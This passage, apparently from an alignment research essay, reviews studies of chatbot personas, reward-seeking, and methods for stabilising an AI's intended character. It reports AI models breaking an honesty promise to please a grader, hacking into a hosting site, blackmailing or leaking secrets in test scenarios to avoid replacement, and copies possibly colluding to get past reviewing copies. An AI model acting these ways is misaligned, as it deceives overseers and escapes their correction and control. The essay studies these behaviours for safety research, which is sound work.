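Marks and colleagues describe several views of where a chatbot's goals come from. The simulator view, in which they compare the network to an operating system, holds that any goals in the output belong to the Assistant, not the network. On this view, post-training may add simple machinery, such as a filter for sexual content, but nothing that pursues its own goals.

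On the opposite view, the network is itself an agent and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. AI researchers call this agent a shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and describe the Assistant as its mask. The shoggoth's aims might be unlike any person's. It could also stop playing the Assistant in circumstances unlike its training, so even a perfect understanding of the Assistant wouldn't let us predict what the system would do.

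On the router view, which lies in between, post-training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to write, and the choices can serve a goal that no character has. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged, and the network can write a keen debater or a gentle listener. Half the users prefer the debater and half the listener. After each message, a user has a 10 per cent chance of leaving if the character suits them and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the network always writes the debater, it sends an average of 10 messages to users who like debate and 3.3 to the rest, or 6.7 overall.

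Now suppose the network starts with the debater but switches to the listener if the user's first reply sounds bored. Users who prefer the listener then receive 8 messages on average, and the overall average rises to 9. The debater wants to win arguments and the listener wants to comfort people. Neither wants to prolong the conversation, but the system behaves as though it does.

A router can also deceive people without a dishonest character. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to write a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial would be sincere. A search of the activations for signs of a lying character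 might catch Alice but miss the switch to Bob.

Reinforcement learning can teach a network to make choices of this general kind. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a network can learn to use different strategies from the pre-training data for different problems, instead of settling on one, though these strategies were ways of solving problems, not characters. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude compared with the characters it chooses from, so its goal would be easy to guess from the training, and it might not work in unfamiliar situations.

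The text that models produce when the Assistant breaks down is evidence against the strongest hidden-agent view. When a user asks a chatbot to repeat a word such as "company" many times, it may eventually lapse into text that resembles its pre-training data. Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, continued what appears to be a Python program for calling Anthropic's models. In both cases, the network without the Assistant seems to be predicting documents. These cases show no sign of a hidden agent, but they can't rule one out, because a capable agent might have reasons to stay hidden.

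### A coin that lands the convenient way

The coin-flip test is harder to explain if the model is a purely neutral simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message with the coin result that led to its preferred task. Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks the model likes with each of five it dislikes, and wrote two versions of every pair, swapping which task heads led to, so a liking for the word "heads" can't explain the result. The base model typically showed no such preference, so post-training seems to have caused it.

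On the hidden-agent view, the network has acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. On the simulator view, the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters the network writes, including the user. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. A story can move towards an outcome that none of its characters intends, as when a novel about a helpful AI builds towards the AI's corruption. The router view explains the least, because the speaker is already the user.

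Leakage seems an incomplete explanation. A user with the Assistant's tastes would hope for the pleasant task, but that hope wouldn't change how the coin lands. Either the network predicts that this user will lie about the toss, or the preference has spread from characters to events, which is the story explanation.

A more mundane possibility is that post-training made the network avoid any text likely to lead to harm, just as it abandons a list of instructions for making anthrax. Researchers could test this with pairs of harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant finds tedious. They could also change the text so that a human chemist, rather than the Assistant, will do whichever task the coin selects. If the preference survived both changes, neither avoidance of harmful text nor a story that favours the Assistant would easily explain it. Marks and colleagues think the existing result does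 little to decide between the views.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each output. The grader is usually automatic, such as a set of software tests or another model. The model being trained might therefore learn to pursue high scores, a goal the intended Assistant doesn't have. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

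Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means scoring highly by actions the developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates the difference with a well-known boat-racing program that hacked its reward by spinning in circles for points, though it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model that considers faking a test result but writes honest code because it expects a grader to notice would be seeking reward without hacking it.

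Honest code looks the same whatever the motive, so Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, including news articles and company memos, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite versions. For one copy, the grader preferred double quotation marks in Python code and users preferred single ones. For the other copy, these preferences were the other way round. Both copies then wrote code. If R is the proportion of programs that mostly use double quotation marks, the measure is

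Δ = log odds of R (grader prefers double, users single) − log odds of R (grader prefers single, users double)

A positive value means that the model favours the grader's preference. The documents have to give the grader and someone else opposing preferences, because otherwise a model may infer that everyone wants the same thing. In an early trial, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law required a certain code style. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. When the documents described opposing preferences, the method correctly identified which of the grader, users or leadership a model had learned to please, at least on short Python tasks.

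Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against other parties. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete its task. The documents gave the grader one preference and OpenAI's leadership the opposite one. The model broke its promise at these rates:

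| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Changing the earlier checkpoint's belief about the grader doubled the odds that it would break its promise, a shift of about 1 bit. The same change multiplied the later checkpoint's odds by 68, or about 6 bits. The later checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before it had seen any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour, while those in which it rewarded honesty made the checkpoint mostly honest. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well, even when the leadership wanted the opposite.

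Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, increasing the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's activations represent tasks differently depending on how easy they are to hack. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was using that representation.

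These results mainly cover coding, and the o3 checkpoints were not the released product. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. This single course project is weak evidence, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, nevertheless writes that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

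A reward-seeker might still be a character. Pre-training text is full of students who write what the examiner wants to read, and post-training could select a character like that. We would then expect related traits, such as eagerness to please anyone in authority. But the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little during the o3 run, which suggests the model learned something specific about graders rather than general deference. A better test would look for traits that such students share but that don't affect the score.

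Højmark and colleagues' measure also can't show why a model seeks approval. The model may value the score itself, or it may seek approval to protect some other aim from further training. In the second case, the model could be a hidden agent or a character with a secret, and it would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it.

### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Developers don't have to reward reward-seeking directly for it to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this kind of change with the Price equation, from evolutionary biology. If training only makes some existing replies more common and others rarer, the equation is

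change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is how strongly a reply shows the trait, and w is proportional to the factor by which training multiplies that reply's probability. Their covariance is positive if replies that show the trait tend to gain more. The study's first illustration was a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and the trait was only correlated with it. Positively correlated traits became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

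Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10 per cent of its attempts, and these succeed 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the others. If each round of training multiplies an attempt's probability in proportion to its success rate, the 10 per cent rises to 12.9 per cent after one round and 66 per cent after ten. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, with the success rate in place of the probability of a text given a character. Each round adds 0.4 bits in favour of thinking about the grader.

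Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement-learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

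A simple example shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose 1,000 rounds of training are divided equally among several environments. Each round adds 0.1 bits in favour of a habit that works only in that environment, and 0.05 bits in favour of a general strategy that works everywhere. Each local habit starts 10 bits ahead of the general strategy. With two environments, each habit gains 50 bits and so does the general strategy, so the habits stay 10 bits ahead. With ten environments, each habit gains only 10 bits while the general strategy still gains 50, so the general strategy finishes 30 bits ahead.

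In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking similarly came to dominate when the environments were varied enough, even if it started out very improbable. The model assumes that a motivation that succeeds in one environment grows stronger in others, which may not hold in real training. General strategies also aren't necessarily bad. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic is useful in many environments too.

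### When the shortest rule is not the Assistant

Like a character, reward-seeking replaces many separate habits with one short rule: "Work out what the grader rewards and do it." The intended Assistant also makes separate habits unnecessary, since a helpful and honest character knows roughly what to do in any environment. Varied environments therefore don't by themselves favour reward-seeking over the intended Assistant, but graders' mistakes do.

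Suppose 10 of 1,000 training tasks have faulty tests that reward a wrong answer. The intended Assistant correctly describes the rewarded behaviour in the other 990. There are about 2^78 ways to choose 10 tasks from 1,000, so recording which tasks are the exceptions takes about 78 bits. A reward-seeker needs no such list if it can tell from each task what the grader will accept. It needs a good model of graders, but a network trained on a lot of text about software testing and AI training may already have one.

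Training doesn't have to fit every exception, so 78 bits is an overestimate of the pressure. Still, a small advantage can build up. If the Assistant succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and the reward-seeker also passes the faulty 1 per cent, the reward-seeker gains 0.018 bits in each round. After 1,000 rounds, the gain is 18 bits, enough to overcome prior odds of about one to 250,000.

Many training methods also charge for moving away from the starting model. They subtract β times the KL divergence from the reward, and the best distribution over texts x is then

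P(x) ∝ P₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where P₀ is the starting model and r(x) is the reward. A behaviour that starts 10 bits behind catches up if it earns about 7β more reward. With a large β, the starting model's familiar characters remain likely. With a small one, differences in reward can outweigh almost any prior.

Training can reinforce the reward-seeker only if it appears, however, and a behaviour with a probability of one in 250,000 may never occur. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasises that exploration determines which motivations are ever exposed to reward. It treats motivations mainly as the high-level features a network uses to simulate personas, so on its account, reinforcement learning may still be selecting among characters. The model's starting point also matters, because of an effect that Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on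 RL dynamics* describes as the rich getting richer. If the Assistant produces most of the early behaviour, it also receives most of the reinforcement.

Training could also favour motivations other than reward-seeking in this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a family of simple motivations that lead to whatever behaviour training selects. The post says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because better training methods could make the intended motivations nearly as successful.

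The two kinds of model behave differently when no competent grader is present. A good reward-seeker behaves well under oversight, so it also looks safe in tests. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded this, so the models must have generalised from the pursuit of high reward. An honest Assistant that had only picked up a few bad habits would have been less likely to invent a new one.

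### A predictor that sees the results of its actions

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues that reinforcement learning should lead a predictor to develop a model of itself, because it acts and then sees the results. During pre-training, the network's predictions have no effect on the text it reads. Once its outputs influence its later inputs, it can predict those inputs better by modelling the system that produced the outputs. It can also use that model to choose outputs that bring about particular inputs, which would be a form of agency.

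The compression argument also applies to the network's own abilities. Suppose a model's programs pass their tests 90 per cent of the time in Python and 40 per cent in a rare language, and it uses each language half the time. Predicting each result takes an average of 0.93 bits using only the overall pass rate of 65 per cent, but 0.72 bits using the rate for each language. These rates are specific to the network, and a human author in the training text would have different ones. They also stay the same from one conversation to the next, so they are worth storing in the weights.

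Reinforcement learning usually trains the network only to write better outputs, though, not to predict test results, so it doesn't directly reward those saved bits. It would favour a self-model mainly through its effect on the score. A model that represents itself as unreliable in the rare language can check its work more carefully and pass more often.

But a self-model may still be a character. The network could store the same facts as the Assistant's knowledge of its own strengths and weaknesses, just as a novelist might write a programmer who knows she is bad at Fortran. Marks and colleagues note that pre-training text now includes descriptions of earlier chatbots, so later networks have an AI character to build on. Llama uses the Assistant as a reference point when it judges who wrote a text. This is consistent with the self-model being a character, but also with a separate self that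 has the Assistant's habits.

To test whether the self-model belongs to the Assistant or is shared among characters, we could ask a model to predict its own mistakes while it plays different characters. If the self-model belongs to the Assistant, a model playing a pirate should predict the pirate's mistakes, or predict poorly. If the pirate's private reasoning relied on the network's real success rates even where the Assistant got them wrong, the characters would share the self-model.

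## Ways to keep the intended character in place

If a model infers its character from text, the log odds of the intended Assistant equal a prior plus the evidence in the context. Developers can raise the prior, so displacing the Assistant takes more contrary text, or make contrary text count for less. They can also bypass the inference by controlling the model's activations directly.

This scheme is partly an analogy. Nobody can read a chatbot's prior from its weights, and training that makes the Assistant more likely usually also changes what the Assistant is like. A model that seeks reward may not be inferring a character at all. But the scheme suggests how each method could fail. For example, raising the Assistant's prior only delays a change of character.

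### Better role models in the training text

Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to resemble the AIs in its pre-training text, and many of those, such as HAL 9000, are bad role models. They recommend adding stories about AIs that behave admirably. These stories could also supply traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pre-training four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI chooses between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as making its successor loyal to its own values. For 2,671 of these questions, language models wrote thousands of news articles, stories and other documents about AIs in similar situations. In one version the AIs chose well, and in the other they chose badly. The documents made up about 1 per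 cent of the training text. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent reduces the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of eight, or about 3 bits. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent, a difference of 2.4 bits. If this effect carried over to a conversation, three contrary messages worth one bit each would cancel it. The added documents also lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

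The effect may not extend far beyond multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same documents in midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, on models the size of o4-mini. The models then underwent reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but no safety training. On the original questions, they still differed in the expected direction, but by less. On tests where the models acted as agents and could cheat or break rules secretly, their average scores did not differ significantly.

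In ordinary chat, the documents about badly behaved AIs helped about as much as those about well-behaved ones. The role-model explanation doesn't easily explain this, because it predicts that bad examples do harm. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient to the model. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after post-training, their model trained with added bad examples was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

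### Explaining the character before training it

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one character. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which the Assistant expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a preference for American things. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the conversations fit both characters, the documents determined which one each copy learned, as a prior would.

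They then applied the method to a safety test in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Training on documents that explain the intended character, then on ordinary conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen 2.5 32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen 3 32B. Neither stage alone came close to these reductions. With far more training conversations, including written reasoning, Qwen 3 did about as well without the documents.

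Anthropic uses a similar method for Claude, based on a constitution that describes Claude's intended character and the reasons for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the advantage lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

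The researchers also compared kinds of training conversation. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the replies also discussed the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The most efficient conversations showed the Assistant advising a user who faced a dilemma. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of the AI resisting temptation itself. Giving advice has little in common with the tested actions, so this result is good evidence that the training changed something as general as a character.

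But the model doesn't always speak as that character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after the new training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how much contrary training such a prior can withstand. The models chose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 per cent.

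The 164 conflicting examples were only 2 per cent of the total, but the other 98 per cent contained no evidence about the motive. If a charter-follower makes the profitable choice by mistake one time in ten, and a profit-seeker makes it nine times in ten, each conflicting example supplies 3.2 bits of evidence for profit-seeking, and all 164 supply about 520. An ideal predictor would have switched too. A prior can determine the motive when training is ambiguous, but not when training consistently rewards something else.

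The change was also hard to detect by talking to the model, because both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often. Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. In Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 per cent after training on examples, but by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and still chose profit.

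### Character training

Companies now train a chatbot's manner and values deliberately, which they call character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the method. It has three steps:

1. Researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as a willingness to tease users gently.
2. A larger model answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers them without it. Training then makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely.
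3. The trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, including biographies of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on this text.

The third step fills in details that ten statements leave out. This should work if a character is a bundle of correlated traits.

The three models in the study ranked about 150 traits when allowed to choose which to express. The average correlation between their rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same constitutions.

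The trained characters also withstood attempts to break them. *An Introduction to Character Training*, by study co-author Nathan Lambert, summarises the results: characters assigned by a system prompt broke easily and steering was inconsistent across models, but trained characters kept showing their traits. We would expect this if a system prompt is just part of the evidence, which later messages can outweigh, while training changes the prior. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the attacks used prompts, not further training.

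In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested persistence in a larger training programme. They added a small number of conversations that rewarded honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model trained with the same amount of computation. Even when all the added conversations were about health, the model became less deceptive and less prone to reward hacking in other areas.

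They then told both models to play a bad medical adviser. According to the full paper, the specially trained model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, a smaller drop than the other model's. When told to play a careful adviser, both improved by similar amounts. The training therefore helped the model resist harmful characters without making it ignore assigned characters in general. The model was also more resistant to fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the benefit may come from reinforcement learning of any kind.

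Training models on general traits may improve safety with less training data than training them on lists of forbidden acts. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trained models on abstract personality traits without mentioning harms. It reports that these models resisted attacks about as well as models trained with earlier methods, despite being trained on a thousandth as many examples, and were better at resisting kinds of attack not seen in training.

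### Making contrary evidence count for less

Inoculation prompting makes a bad training example imply less about the Assistant by adding an instruction that requests the bad behaviour. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues developed along with persona vectors, is meant to do the same inside the network.

Suppose a developer has to fine-tune a model on useful data that would also make it sycophantic. The developer adds the persona vector for sycophancy to the model's activations throughout training. Since the vector already makes sycophantic answers likely, the loss on those answers is low, and training shifts the weights less toward sycophancy. If the method works, the developer can then remove the vector and have a model that learned the rest of the data without the sycophancy. In Bayesian terms, the vector has already accounted for the evidence. The analogy is looser here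 than it is for an instruction, because the vector doesn't give the network a reason for the sycophantic answers.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that preventative steering only partly protected models from picking up unwanted traits in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, the models' scores for these traits rose to between 89 and 100 per cent. The strongest preventative steering left sycophancy at 28 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 60 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B and 76 per cent in Qwen 2.5 14B. Hallucination stayed between 70 and 95 per cent.

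The models' general knowledge hardly changed, but how often they refused harmful requests did. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on the hallucination data had apparently weakened its refusals, and attacks on one safety test succeeded 72 per cent of the time. Steering during training reduced this to 4 per cent, a much larger effect than it had on hallucination. Steering for sycophancy had mixed effects. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for instance, compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, but such side effects are to be expected because vectors for different traits overlap.

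A developer can instead add evidence for the intended character during a conversation. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and demonstrated a format. This increased compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four other tasks with strict formats. A similar exchange with no mention of identity worked equally well, so the improvement didn't depend on reminding the model who it was.

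### Capping the activations

Activation capping works on the internal state directly. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and, at each token, correct any activations that fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum position allowed along that axis. The inner product ⟨h, v⟩ gives the current position. If it is above τ, the correction is zero. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2v, which moves the position to 5 and leaves the part of h perpendicular to the axis unchanged.

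Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the activations, which a long enough context can outweigh. Capping adds as much as is needed to keep the activations at or above a minimum along the axis, so no amount of contrary text can push them below it at the capped layers. However, this guarantee covers only that one direction, and a position on the axis is not a probability.

Lu and colleagues chose the minimum by measuring the positions of 912,000 answers, which the models gave as themselves or in other roles, and testing four percentiles of those positions. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. They report that it is close to the default Assistant's average position, so capping brings stray replies back to the Assistant's usual state. Capping a single layer had little effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

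They tested these settings on 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave a success rate of 26 to 35 per cent. The same requests without an assigned character succeeded at most 4.5 per cent of the time. The researchers also used these prompts and tests to choose the settings, so results on new prompts and tests may be less favourable.

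A capped model can still play a role. In the insider-trading example, capped Qwen agreed to act as a broker but refused the user's requests or suggested legal alternatives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that capping can catch slow drift in sensitive conversations, which character training alone may not prevent. The two methods could complement each other, since character training sets the model's persona at the start of a conversation and capping limits how far it can drift.

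### Pre-training on one character

*Concrete research ideas on AI personas* suggests testing a more radical approach, in which one consistent character writes all of a network's pre-training text. The network would then have no author to infer, and might never learn to take on a character from the context. This would remove the evidence term instead of outweighing it. The idea fits Xie and colleagues' finding that small networks learned from context only when their training documents had a hidden property to infer.

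There are at least three difficulties. First, the text would still vary in subject and format, so the network would still learn to adapt to its context, and that ability might extend to characters, just as Yan and colleagues' networks could predict unfamiliar dice. Second, a single author still writes about other people. A network that can write a villain's dialogue in a novel might continue as the villain after enough of it. A separate question in the post is whether models could learn about people only in the third person. Third, no suitable body of text exists. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens for fairly small models. Another language model would have to rewrite that much text in one voice, and its flaws would then be in all of it.

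Researchers could run a small version of the experiment by pre-training two models on the same facts, written in many voices for one model and in a single voice for the other. They could then measure N*, the number of in-character examples needed to make each model adopt a new persona. If the idea is right, N* should be much higher for the single-voice model. They should also test whether that model can still learn a labelling rule from the context, because a model that ignored all examples would be stable but not very useful.

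*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes two further tests of how firmly training has attached a character to a model. One edits the model's weights to remove the direction associated with refusal. The other replaces the usual chat format with five plain exchanges between a user and an assistant, to check whether the character depends on the format.

### What a stable character costs

All these methods can stabilise the wrong character. One of the eleven characters that Maiya and colleagues trained was a saboteur who hides malice in helpful advice, and they used the same three steps for it as for the kind ones. Capping holds the model near the Assistant that post-training produced, even if that Assistant is sycophantic. Developers therefore need to test a character before they entrench it and be able to change it afterwards.

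Resistance to context could also make a model ignore legitimate instructions and corrections. A message saying "you have misread the patient's chart" may be manipulation, or it may be the most important fact in the conversation. A model that generally discounts contrary text will discount the message in either case. OpenAI's results suggest that it is better to make openness to correction one of the character's traits, so that the model can respond to a correction without changing character. Even with a stable character, the model still has to judge which corrections are legitimate.

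Fiction and role-play need flexibility too. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models' performance steadier across 16 assigned personas, but could make the models worse at staying in character when a user wanted them to. None of the four capability tests used for capping measured creative writing, so they could have missed a similar loss. Some products also need a different character. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

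Finally, a character shared by every copy of a model may help the copies act together. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* asks whether character training increases this risk. Copies with the same aims and habits could predict each other's choices without communicating, which matters if developers use one copy to check another's work. Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 1 per cent of tasks, and a second copy fails to object 1 per cent of the time. If these failures are independent, a shortcut gets past the second copy once in 10,000 tasks. If the same trait causes both failures, that could rise to once in 100. To find out which figure is closer, developers could have a differently trained model review the same work and count how often it objects to work the copy approved.
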